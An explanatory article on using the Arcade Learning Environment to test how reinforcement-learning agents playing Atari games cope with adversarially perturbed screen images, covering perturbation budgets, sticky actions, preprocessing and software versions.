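# The Arcade Learning Environment as a test of how game-playing agents cope with altered inputs

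## Background: agents that learn from reward, and tests with altered inputs

A standard trained agent wins the Atari table-tennis game Pong 21 to 0, but loses 21 to 0 when an adversary changes each pixel of the screen image by at most 1/255 of its range. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, measured both scores over 50 games.

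The agent plays inside the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software built around an emulator of the Atari 2600 games console that lets a program play the console's games and receive screens and rewards. Researchers mostly use the ALE to compare learning methods. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) were among the first to use it to measure how a trained agent's score changes when images are altered before they reach the agent.

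### The loop of observation, action and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. In Pong, the observation is the screen image (usually a stack of the most recent ones), the action is a joystick movement, and the reward is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. The action changes the state of the game, and the next image shows the result. An episode is one full game, which ends when one side reaches 21 points.

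The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for rewards, and the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In an Atari game, the state is the content of the console's memory, and the screen shows only part of it. Much of the literature does not distinguish the state from the observation. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook (Bista, 2026), uses s for either one. The difference matters when someone alters the image but not the game.

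A policy, written π, is the rule that turns an observation into an action. It may be deterministic, with one fixed action for each observation, or stochastic, with a probability for every action. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, and the return is the sum of all future rewards, each discounted by its distance in time:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the value Zhang and colleagues used, a point scored 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as one scored now. Discounting is used in training, but published comparisons normally report the undiscounted sum of rewards.

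Two further quantities build on the return. The state value V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a), or Q-value, is the return to expect if the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy recommends, and follows the policy afterwards. If the ball is heading for the bottom of the screen, "down" has a higher action value than "up", although the point that makes the difference may be many steps away. For the best possible policy the action values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

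Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states.

### Two kinds of agent

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes in the image and estimates the value of each available action. The agent plays the action with the highest estimate. During training, it also makes some random moves to try out alternatives, and it stores what happened in a memory. The training program draws random batches from that memory and adjusts the network's weights to bring the two sides of the Bellman equation closer together. A second copy of the network, which the program updates only occasionally, supplies the right-hand side as a target, so that the target doesn't move with every adjustment.

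A DQN chooses the action with the highest estimated value, however small the margin. If the network estimates 0.52 for "up" and 0.51 for "down", the agent moves up, just as it would if the estimates were 0.9 and 0.1. A slight change to the image that raises the estimate for "down" above the one for "up" therefore makes the agent move down instead.

Policy-gradient agents do without this detour through action values. Their network puts out probabilities for the actions directly, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of the others. Three algorithms of this family recur in the experiments on altered inputs:

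- Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) collects whole runs of play before each update and limits how far the update may move the policy.
- Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) gathers experience in parallel and updates from small batches. A second output, the critic, estimates the state value and so supplies the "expected" in "better than expected".
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also has a critic and also keeps the steps small, with a simpler device than TRPO's. It divides the new probability of an action by the old one and gives no further credit for pushing this ratio out of a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2.

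When the actions are real numbers, such as the torques on a robot's joints, there is no finite list to rank, so a PPO agent typically outputs the centre of a bell curve and draws its action from that curve. Whether the actions are discrete or continuous, a small change to the input shifts the PPO agent's probabilities gradually, whereas a DQN's chosen action either stays the same or switches to another.

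### An adversary that changes only the observation

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, counts tampering with observations among the most studied attacks on such agents. The standard definition is Zhang and colleagues' state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the game is in state s, an adversary replaces the observation with v(s), chosen from a set B(s) of permitted alternatives. The agent chooses its action from π(a | v(s)), as if v(s) were the true state, but the game continues from s. The next state follows p(s′ | s, a), and the reward also depends on the true state. In Pong, for example, altering the observation does not move the ball or either paddle.

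The adversary in this definition chooses an input based only on the present state and follows the same rule throughout. It cannot change the agent's weights, the score or the rules of the game. The strongest adversary against a given policy lowers the value of every state as far as B(s) allows. Zhang and colleagues proved that a repeated calculation, similar to the one for ordinary state values, converges to these lowest values. For screen images, B(s) contains far too many pictures to carry out this calculation in full, so actual attacks approximate it.

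The same work illustrates the definition with a toy game that has three states and two moves, stay and leave. Leaving earns a point in the first state, and staying earns a point in the other two. The best policy earns a point at every step, which at γ = 0.99 adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Suppose an adversary can present any state as any other, and it presents the first state as the second, and the second and third as the first. The policy that was best in the ordinary game now makes the wrong move in every state and earns nothing, the lowest possible total. An agent that tosses a coin at every step earns 50 on average with or without the adversary, because its moves don't depend on what it observes.

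That adversary could swap everything for everything, which leaves the observation with no information in it. A meaningful test needs a smaller B(s), and for images the usual one is

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }

The maximum norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single pixel, and the perturbation budget ε is the limit on that norm. The inputs within this limit form a ball of radius ε around s. All pixels may change at once, and each may rise or fall, as long as none changes by more than ε.

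An 8-bit pixel has 256 brightness levels, from 0 to 255. The program divides these values by 255 before passing the image to the network, so that black is 0 and white is 1. A budget of 1/255, about 0.004, is one brightness level, so a pixel at level 100 may end up anywhere from 99 to 101, including fractions, since the network accepts real numbers. Huang and colleagues also tried ε = 0.001, about a quarter of a level, and found that it could still harm performance, although storing the image in 8 bits again would erase the change. Nobody could deliver such a change through a real display. The adversary in these experiments writes directly into the array of numbers that the network receives, which in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) is the shrunken greyscale frame, not the console's colour picture. The results mainly measure how sensitive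 the network is, and they describe what an intruder could do only with further assumptions.

Another option is to cap the sum of all changes, which permits large changes to a few pixels. Under that limit, Huang and colleagues produced a perturbation in Pong that added a false ball below the real one. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library for such tests, uses the maximum norm for agents with discrete actions and the Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squares, for agents with continuous actions. Two experiments can use the same norm and still have budgets that are not comparable. For simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues apply ε to rescaled sensor readings, so the 0.05 they allow on a walking robot has no fixed relation to 0.05 of a pixel's range.

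### Random noise, worst-case perturbation and visible change

Published work uses the word "robust" for success in three quite different tests.

Random noise is drawn from a fixed distribution, independently of the agent's policy. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, added uniform noise to every frame of Pong. Noise of up to 0.02 (about five brightness levels) made little difference to an A3C agent, but noise of 0.05 (roughly thirteen levels) or more severely reduced its score. For simulated robots, *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws noise from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so its standard deviation does not limit the size of the noise as ε would. Passing a test with random noise would show that the agent tolerates undirected errors of that size, such as those from an imperfect sensor.

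A worst-case perturbation has the same kind of budget, but an adversary chooses it to do the most harm, usually with knowledge of the network's weights. Kos and Song made the same Pong agent fail this way with much smaller perturbations than random noise required. Simple arithmetic explains a good part of the gap. Suppose the network's output were a weighted sum of the 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels in a frame, with all weights of the same size w, some positive and some negative. The adversary adds ε to pixels with positive weights and subtracts it from those with negative weights. Every resulting change to the sum has the same sign, so the sum moves by 7,056 · ε · w. With random signs, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically moves by about √7,056 = 84 times ε · w. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Huang and colleagues point out that they often behave like one over surprisingly large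 regions of their input.

Passing the worst-case test would show that no image within the budget can spoil the agent's play. That is a strong statement, and an attack that fails does not establish it, for the attack may simply be a poor one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, give a telling case with a standard PPO agent that controls a simulated two-legged walker. All perturbations had the same budget:

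| Perturbation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 4,622 |
| Random noise | 4,628 |
| First two purpose-built attacks | 4,584 and 4,507 |
| Three stronger attacks | 1,062, 719 and 336 |

Anyone who had stopped after the second attack would have called this agent robust.

The third test makes changes that a person can see. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) brightened, blurred, rotated and shifted the screen without using information about the policy. Each change lowered a trained Pong agent's score to about −21. The game still continued from s, so the changes fit the formal definition of the adversary, but v(s) lay far outside a ball of radius 1/255. The brightness setting for Pong, for example, multiplied each pixel value by 1.7 and added 40 levels.

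Other visible changes alter the game's objects, speed or rules rather than only the agent's observations. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the cases by which probability changes. Noise on the observation alters p(o | s), the chance of receiving observation o in state s, while noise on the action alters the effective transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a). *RobustRLlib* (2026), another software library, adds changed dynamics and delayed signals as separate categories. An agent that passes a test with visible changes has learned something that still applies in the altered version, such as where the ball is heading, and that does not depend on one exact arrangement of pixel values.

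Success in one test guarantees success in another in only one case. An agent that withstands every perturbation within ε also withstands any random noise that stays within ε. Passing this worst-case test does not guarantee that an agent can handle a brighter screen or a faster ball. Korkmaz found that agents trained against worst-case perturbations were more vulnerable than standard agents to several of the visible changes.

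## What the Arcade Learning Environment provides

### The console and the emulator

The Atari 2600 came out in 1977, stayed on sale for more than a decade, and had over 500 games. Its processor ran at 1.19 MHz, and a cartridge typically held 2 to 4 kilobytes of program. Everything that could change during a game, such as object positions and timers, had to fit into the console's 128 bytes of working memory, though a few cartridges added extra memory. The picture measured 160 by 210 pixels, with a palette of 128 colours. The joystick had three positions on each of two axes and a single button, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible inputs, including doing nothing.

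The 128 bytes of memory hold 1,024 bits, so the memory has at most 2¹⁰²⁴ different states. A picture of 33,600 pixels in 128 colours takes 33,600 × 7 = 235,200 bits, so there are 2²³⁵²⁰⁰ possible pictures, and nearly all of them never appear in any game. An adversary who changes pixels one by one will therefore almost always produce a picture that the game could not have drawn and that the agent has not seen in training.

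*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the ALE, which is built on Stella, an open-source emulator that runs Atari 2600 games on a modern computer. Reinforcement learning also requires the current score and a signal that the game is over, and the emulator has no function that gives a program either. For every supported game, the ALE contains a short piece of code that works out both. The reward is normally the change in the score since the previous frame. An episode starts at the first frame after a reset and stops when the game ends or reaches an optional limit on the number of frames. Some games need such a limit. In Tennis, for example, an agent could make the game last forever by never serving.

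The commands are the same for every game, so a researcher can run one learning program on dozens of games without rewriting it. The program can read the screen, the 128 bytes of memory, or both. It can also save the emulator's complete state and return to it later. Planning programs use this to try several continuations from the same position, and an experimenter can use it to replay the same moment with and without an altered image. The console drew 60 frames per second, while the emulator could run at up to 6,000 in 2012. Agents are now commonly trained for 200 million frames, which is about 38 days of play at the console's original speed.

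The reward measures only the score, so in some games an agent can collect small rewards in an endless loop and ignore what a human player would regard as the point of the game. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warn of this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a review of how researchers had used the software in its first years.

### One step of Pong

A Python program can reach the ALE through Gymnasium, a library that offers many learning environments with the same commands. The example on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, has this line at its centre:

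`obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)`

Suppose an agent playing Pong chooses to move its paddle up while the ball is flying towards the opponent. The program passes that action's number to the step function. With a frame skip of 4, the emulator receives the same joystick input for four frames, or a fifteenth of a second of play. In each frame, the game's code moves the ball and the paddles, and the ALE calculates the reward as the change in score since the previous frame. If the ball passes the opponent's paddle in the third frame, the rewards for the four frames are 0, 0, 1 and 0, and the function returns their sum, 1.

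The function returns four other values. `obs` is the new screen image. `terminated` is false because neither side has reached 21 points. `truncated` would be true if a limit on the number of frames had cut the game short. `info` holds further details that the agent normally does not use.

An adversary that alters observations acts between two such calls. It takes `obs`, adds its perturbation and passes the result to the agent, so experiments with altered images require no change to the ALE.

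The Atari 2600 version of Pong is more complex than it looks. A game can easily last 10,000 time steps. The player's paddle moves only in every other frame, and Bellemare and colleagues found that predicting its position exactly requires knowing the last 18 actions. The versions of Pong that researchers had written for their own experiments had simpler mechanics and often represented the whole state of the game with five or six numbers.

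### Why these games, and what the first agents scored

Bellemare and colleagues wanted to test whether one learning method could handle many tasks, and they gave three reasons for choosing Atari games. The games are varied enough to support a claim of generality. Each was made to challenge human players, so it is interesting enough to represent situations an agent might face in practice. Independent parties wrote the games, so the researchers could not tailor the tasks to their own methods, even unintentionally. The third reason also applies to tests of robustness, because nobody designed the games to make neural networks look fragile or robust.

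Having many games also let the team tune their methods on some games and test them on others, as is standard elsewhere in machine learning. They tuned on five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and tested on 50 others, drawn at random from 123 candidates selected from Wikipedia's list of Atari games. DISCO, a method that looks for moving objects on the screen and sorts them into classes, did reasonably well in the tuning games, but its performance dropped sharply in the unseen ones, which testing only on the tuning games would not have revealed.

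This split tests the learning method rather than the finished agent. For each test game, a new agent trained for 5,000 episodes and was then scored on 500 more episodes of the same game. No agent played a game that differed from the one it had practised. The ordinary ALE score therefore doesn't measure how agents cope with altered inputs, and anyone who wants to test this has to add the alterations.

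The first learners were simple by later standards. They estimated action values as weighted sums of hand-designed features, such as which colours appear in which part of the screen, and there were five sets of features, one of them drawn from the console's memory. For comparison, the team let a program choose random actions and asked a beginner who had never played Atari games to play five episodes of each of several games:

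| Game | Best of five learners | Random play | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix (tuning game) | 987 | 288 | 620 |
| Seaquest (tuning game) | 665 | 108 | 156 |
| Boxing | 44 | −1 | −2 |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,459 | 712 | 6,087 |
| Zaxxon | 3,365 | 0 | 820 |

One of the five learners, BASS, beat the beginner in all of these games. This is weak evidence of skill, because the comparison covers one inexperienced person and a few selected games, and Bellemare and colleagues did not present it as an accurate human benchmark. In Pong, the best learner averaged −19.0, only slightly better than the −20.9 for random play. A search program that used saved emulator states to look ahead scored a perfect 21, but it took about 15 seconds to choose each action.

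Like the random player, two other comparison programs ignored the screen. One held a single joystick position for the whole game, and the other did the same except for an occasional random input. The learners beat all three programs in 40 of the 55 games, but in the other 15 at least one of the three did as well as or better than any learner. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, holding one position earned 21.0 points, while the best learner earned 19.1.

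### The Brute, a learner that plays from memory

The original console had no source of randomness, and the ALE starts each game from the same state. In almost all games, the same sequence of joystick inputs therefore produces the same frames every time. An agent can score well by memorising one good sequence and replaying it. Control engineers call such a policy open-loop, whereas a closed-loop policy reacts to what it observes.

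Machado and colleagues describe the Brute, a learner designed to exploit the environment's determinism. The Brute treats the complete history h of actions and observations since the start of the game as its state, rather than trying to recognise situations on the screen. It stores every history it has experienced in a tree rooted at the start of the game.

After each game the program goes back along the path it has just taken, from the last step to the first, and updates its estimates:

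q(h, a) = r(h, a) + γ · max over b of q(h′, b)

Here h′ is the history that results from taking action a after h. The formula resembles the Bellman equation, but it doesn't average over possible next states, because in a deterministic game each action leads to only one next state. Trying an action once is therefore enough to learn its immediate result permanently. The program gives untried actions a value of minus infinity, so the estimate never exceeds what the agent could achieve from that point.

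In the next game, the Brute repeats the best sequence it has found and occasionally inserts a random action, which opens a new branch. If the branch leads to a higher score, it becomes part of the best sequence. Random actions become rarer at points the program has visited often, so it increasingly tries new actions in the later, less explored parts of the game. This works because a single input in an Atari game seldom matters much, and the program only needs to improve one long sequence gradually.

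After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, about twice as many as a DQN, and 1,432 in Space Invaders against the DQN's 673. It did worse than the DQN in Beam Rider, Freeway and Seaquest. In an earlier evaluation with different rules, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. Memorised play can score higher than the Brute did. In Freeway the Brute earned only 1.1 points, although a program that held one joystick position had earned 21.

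### Random starts and sticky actions

Researchers tried several ways to stop agents from scoring well through memorised play. A popular one has the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, called no-ops, at the start of each test game. The number ranges from 0 to some maximum k. This disrupts a single fixed sequence, but the game is still deterministic after the no-ops, so a program with enough memory can learn a sequence for each of the at most k + 1 openings. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well under this rule, and that the no-ops have no effect in Freeway. Starting from positions taken from human play has the same weakness. It also makes scores hard to compare, since an agent that enters a game of Pong halfway through can no longer score 21 points.

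Another option is to replace some of the agent's actions with random ones. This disturbs a memorised sequence throughout the game, but it can also make an agent that is playing well fail. In Q*bert, for example, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life with one wrong hop at the edge.

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions instead. If the agent has chosen action a for frame t, the emulator executes

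- a, with probability 1 − ς;
- the action it executed in the previous frame, with probability ς.

If an agent keeps choosing the same new action, the probability that the action takes effect k frames late is ςᵏ(1 − ς). (The paper's formula swaps ς and 1 − ς, but this version follows from the definition.) At the usual value of ς = 0.25, the new action takes effect at once 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time and two frames late 5% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about six milliseconds. If the agent decides every four frames, its new action fails to take effect within that period only once in 4⁴ = 256 times.

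The emulator executes only actions the agent has chosen, and the agent can change its action at any time. In Q*bert, it can release the joystick shortly before landing at the edge and will most likely be safe. If every input were delayed by a random but fixed amount, the old command would continue until the delay ended, and the player would fall off more often.

Delays of this size should be a minor nuisance for an agent that watches the screen, but they add up for one that replays a memorised sequence. Each switch to a different action happens on time with probability 0.75, so the probability that ten switches all happen on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. For a hundred switches, it is below one in a trillion. A late input may do no harm at first, but from then on the game no longer matches the one in which the sequence was recorded.

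Machado and colleagues measured the effect with the Brute and a DQN in the five tuning games. The last column gives Bellemare and colleagues' scores for random play:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 288 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 435 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 0.0 |
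| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 108 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 156 |

With sticky actions, the Brute scores about the same as random play in all five games. This comparison is approximate because the random scores come from the earlier study, which used somewhat different settings. The DQN lost 11% of its score in Asterix and almost nothing in the other games. A third learner, which used weighted sums of features like the ones from 2012, lost between 1% and 19%. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute's scores fell substantially, which is fair, though the third learner's 19% loss in Space Invaders is not negligible.

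In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone compared two agents produced by simulated evolution, one evolved in deterministic games and the other in games with random disturbances. The first agent scored higher in the deterministic games but did much worse when mild randomness of any kind was added, while the second held up better. Some of the first agent's advantage in the deterministic games had evidently come from memorised moves.

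Machado and colleagues describe sticky actions as a test of an agent's robustness to perturbation. Sticky actions alter the action on its way to the emulator and leave the image intact, so a DQN's good result on this test doesn't show that it will do well with altered images. Delayed actions have little effect on its score, whereas changing the brightness by one level can make a standard agent lose every point in Pong.

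### Why memorised play would be perfectly robust

Repeatable games are a problem for tests that alter an agent's images, because the agent could win trivially by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring everything it observes. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) give this as their reason for using sticky actions in their Atari experiments, in an appendix to *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They add random noise to an agent's observations as a defence and prove lower bounds on the agent's score.

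The argument takes only a few lines. In a deterministic game, the next state is a function of the present state and the action:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The starting state s₀ is always the same, and each state and action together determine the next state. If the agent plays a fixed list of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, that list therefore determines the entire game, including the score. The altered observation v(s) has no effect, so the score is the same for a perturbation budget of 1/255, a black screen or a picture of a different game.

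In Zhang and colleagues' toy game with three states, the agent that tossed a coin was also immune to the adversary, but it earned only half of the possible points. An agent that replays a memorised sequence of actions can earn the maximum score and pass every test with altered images, including a mathematical proof that no perturbation can lower the score, without having learned anything about coping with altered images.

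Agents trained for robustness can have a milder form of the Brute's problem. A training method that rewards an agent for keeping its behaviour the same under perturbation also rewards it for relying less on the image. If the game is repeatable, the agent may make up for some of the lost information by following a fixed routine, and its robustness would then depend partly on that repeatability. Sticky actions make this much harder, because the routine soon stops matching the game.

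Even with sticky actions, an agent can score well in some games without looking at the screen. Sticky actions do not affect an agent that holds one joystick position, because it never switches actions. In Freeway, this strategy earned 21 points, almost two thirds of the 33.0 that Machado and colleagues' DQN reached after 200 million frames. Altering the screen cannot reduce those 21 points, so an agent's score in Freeway is more informative about robustness when compared with 21 than with zero. In Pong, however, the best single joystick position scored −21.0, the lowest possible result.

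### Reporting a score

Machado and colleagues also found that research groups measured the same thing in different ways and then compared the results. Their main recommendations are:

- End an episode only when the game is over. Some groups end it whenever the agent loses a life, which gives the agent extra information about the game.
- Tune a method on a few games and test it on the others. Some groups had tuned on all games, or separately for each one.
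- Measure training in frames, including those that the frame skip passes over. Good players have longer games, so a fixed number of episodes gives them more practice.
- Report the average of the last 100 training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.
- Use sticky actions.

The fourth point addresses the practice, which spread with the original DQN, of saving the network at regular intervals and reporting the best one. In Centipede, the learner with weighted features averaged 15,600 points after 100 million frames but only 1,189 after 200 million. Reporting the best saved version would have hidden this collapse. The highest of many noisy scores is also too high on average, unless the chosen network is tested again. Experiments on altered images run the same risk because they normally attack a network saved at one point in training.

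Single runs are unreliable too. The original DQN results came from one training run per game. Machado and colleagues trained five DQNs per game, and in Breakout their average score fell from 75 points at 50 million frames to 35 at 200 million.

### The software in 2026

Farama, which now hosts the project, distributes the games with the software. Version 0.12.0 came out on 29 May 2026, according to Farama's *ALE Release Notes* (2026), and the 0.12 series can run in a web browser. Release 0.12.1 on PyPI detects the score and the end of play in more than 100 games, compared with 55 in the first experiments and 60 in Machado and colleagues' benchmark.

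Many Atari games had console switches for different modes and difficulty levels. The ALE originally offered only the default setting, and version 0.6.0 added the other single-player settings in December 2017. At that time, Freeway had 8 modes and 2 difficulty levels, Space Invaders had 16 and 2, and Asteroids had 33 and 2. Pong had 2 of each, and version 0.7.0 added more. Twelve of the 60 games, including Asterix and Montezuma's Revenge, had only one version. The variants change the rules of motion or introduce new actions. Because the games' original programmers made them, they provide ready-made visible changes that no robustness researcher designed. Since 2021, programs can also create their own changes by writing directly to the console's memory.

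The defaults have moved as well. This table compares the settings of the two studies with those of the current software:

| Setting | Bellemare and colleagues | Machado and colleagues | ALE since version 0.7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame skip | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Actions | all 18 | all 18 | only those the game needs |
| Sticky actions | none | ς = 0.25 | adjustable |

Version 0.7.4, released in February 2022, made the change from 5 to 4 frames and from the full to the minimal set of actions. The developers wanted to match the literature that had followed the DQN, so they put comparability with published results ahead of the settings that Machado and colleagues had used. Users control sticky actions with `repeat_action_probability`. Neither the release notes nor the package page gives its current default, so a careful experimenter sets the value explicitly and reports it.

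Version 0.11.0, released in April 2025, added a built-in vectorised environment, which runs many copies of a game at once in C++ and which the developers labelled experimental. It also handles the usual image preparation, such as shrinking images and stacking several frames. A month later, version 0.11.1 corrected errors in how it ended frame skips, handled lost lives and seeded its random numbers. Version 0.12.0 extended it to graphics processors. That version also fixed an error in the continuous joystick actions, available since version 0.10.0, that made a movement down and to the left trigger the wrong action.

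All this makes it risky to compare scores from different papers. Even experiments that use the same environment name can involve different tasks. `ALE/Pong-v5` had a frame skip of 5 and 18 actions in version 0.7.3, but a frame skip of 4 and fewer actions in version 0.7.4. Colour averaging over successive frames was off by default in version 0.5.0, on in 0.5.1 and off again in 0.6.0. Other releases fixed the end-of-game signal in Q*bert and Chopper Command.

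Pong shows how large the differences can be. With sticky actions, all 18 inputs and scores averaged over training episodes, Machado and colleagues' DQN scored 15.1 after 200 million frames. Zhang and colleagues' standard agent averaged 21. Pong, Breakout and Gopher were the only three games in which the new rules lowered scores compared with earlier publications. Most of the six-point gap in Pong probably does not reflect a difference in skill.

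Tests with altered images add further complications. The adversary can alter 15 decisions per second at a frame skip of 4, but only 12 at a frame skip of 5. When all 18 actions are available, several often have the same effect, so an altered image may change the agent's choice without changing its play. Some researchers also shorten the games. Kumar and colleagues ended most of their Pong games after the first point and played Freeway at the harder setting for 250 steps. The safest comparison is between the same agent's scores with and without the perturbation, using the same version and settings.

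## Screen images and joystick actions compared with continuous control

Papers on altered inputs often report results for both Atari games and simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues tested their training methods on both, and Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested a new attack on both in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*. An Atari agent receives images and picks one action from a short list. An agent that controls a simulated robot usually receives between ten and a few hundred measurements and outputs real numbers, such as torques. Both differences affect what a small change to the input can do.

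### From the emulator's picture to the network's input

With a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 160 × 210 pixels, one picture from the emulator consists of 100,800 numbers. A preprocessing program discards most of them before the network receives anything. With the usual settings, it works as follows over the first 16 frames of a game:

1. With a frame skip of four, the agent needs a new picture only after every fourth frame. The program ignores frames 1 and 2.
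2. It merges frames 3 and 4 into one picture by keeping the larger of the two values at each pixel. Researchers call this pooling.
3. It replaces the three colour values of each pixel with a single brightness value.
4. It shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels.
5. It does the same with frames 7 and 8, 11 and 12, and 15 and 16, and passes the four resulting pictures to the network together. This is frame stacking.

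The network therefore receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. The emulator produced about 1.6 million in the same 16 frames.

A frame skip of four and a stack of four are the current defaults according to Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*. (His formula for the stack has a gap of five frames in one place, where a skip of four gives four.)

The phosphors in old televisions faded slowly, so a game could draw an object in every other frame and players still saw a steady picture. Machado and colleagues give this as the reason for pooling, which merges successive frames. Without pooling, the program would keep only frames 4, 8, 12 and 16, and an object drawn only in odd-numbered frames would never reach the network.

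Keeping the larger value of each pixel from the two frames has side effects. A bright object that moves between the frames appears in both places. A dark object that flickers on a bright background disappears, because the background has the larger value. Colour averaging, the older alternative, takes the mean of the two frames and leaves a flickering object with half its contrast against the background.

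Shrinking the picture also loses some detail. Each new pixel covers two and a half rows and almost two columns of the original, or about 4.8 screen pixels. If the program averages over that area, a one-pixel missile that is 200 levels brighter than its background ends up at most 42 levels brighter.

A single picture of Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction, so stacking pictures gives the network information about motion. Four pictures still do not show the full state of the game. Half of the 16 frames leave no trace in the stack. The stack also omits the agent's own actions, and predicting the paddle's exact position in Pong requires the last 18 of them. Castro varied the frame skip and the stack size for a DQN on five games, with five training runs each, and both had a large effect on its scores. He concludes that researchers should treat the ALE's pictures as observations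 of a hidden state rather than the state itself.

The program also simplifies the rewards. Points differ greatly from game to game, so the original DQN clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1, and most agents since have used this or a similar method. An agent trained this way learns to treat a 1-point event the same as a 1,000-point event. Its action values estimate how often it will score, so an adversary that relies on them will reduce the number of scoring events, which is not always the quickest way to reduce the score.

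Most agents reach the ALE through a software library that performs these steps in wrappers, which are layers of code between the emulator and the agent. *Atari*, a documentation page for EnvPool, a library that runs many games in parallel, lists wrappers for skipping frames, resizing images and clipping rewards, among others. Default settings can differ between libraries. In Castro's comparison, two libraries ended an episode by default when the agent lost a life, and two did not.

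### Where the adversary enters the pipeline

In most experiments the adversary alters the network's input after preprocessing. If it instead changed each value in the emulator's colour picture by at most ε, the network's input would also change by at most ε, apart from rounding. This is because taking the larger of two values cannot increase the largest change, and neither can an average with positive weights that add up to 1. The conversion to grey and the usual way of shrinking a picture are both averages of this kind. An agent that withstands every change of up to ε at its input would therefore withstand every change of up to ε on the screen. The reverse does not follow, because some changes to the input may not correspond to any permitted change on the screen.

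With stacked pictures, the experimenter must also choose whether the adversary can alter the whole stack at every decision or each picture only once, on arrival. Each pooled picture stays in the stack for four decisions, so an adversary that alters the whole stack can give the same picture four different perturbations, while one that alters each picture once cannot change the perturbation later. Two experiments with the same ε can therefore give the adversary different amounts of freedom. Zhang and colleagues' formal definition covers the whole-stack version, because it allows the adversary to pick a new v(s) for every state.

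### Many inputs, but not much to see

The simulated robots in this literature mostly run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Their observations are short lists of quantities such as positions and velocities. Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues worked with these sizes:

| Task | Numbers in one observation |
|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 17 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, running) | 17 |
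| Ant (four legs) | 111 |
| Humanoid | 376 |
| Atari, one processed picture | 7,056 |
| Atari, stack of four | 28,224 |

The Atari stack has 75 times as many inputs as Humanoid and about 1,660 times as many as Walker2d. This matters for worst-case perturbations because many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output.

The number of inputs also determines how an adversary can search for a good perturbation. One method uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that outputs the perturbation directly. This adversary has to choose 17 numbers at every step against a Walker2d agent, but 28,224 against an Atari agent that receives stacked screen images. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, it did not learn to attack the Atari agent well within the training time.

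Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by looking at the output instead. If an adversary h replaces observation s with h(s), the agent behaves as if it had a different policy:

π_h(a | s) = π(a | h(s))

In an Atari game, the altered policy is a list of at most 18 probabilities for each state, so the new attack has two parts. For an agent that always plays its preferred action, a learned component, the "director", chooses an action for the agent to take. A second component, the "actor", then searches for a change within the budget that makes the agent take it. The director learns from the rewards which wrong actions do the most damage over the whole game, without having to choose changes to individual pixels. For a robot, the director chooses a target torque vector, and the actor brings the agent's output as close to it as the budget allows.

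Authors often choose Atari games because the observations are high-dimensional images, but these images have little visual detail for their number of inputs. A typical screen has a plain background, a few colours and a handful of small objects, and the four pictures in a stack are nearly the same. The game produces all of this from 128 bytes of memory. Machado and colleagues point out that the emulator's internal state also includes registers and timers, but that the memory and the joystick inputs are enough to work out the next state. An agent that read the memory directly would need 128 numbers, not many more than the 111 for Ant. The memory values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, though, while Ant's measurements vary continuously.

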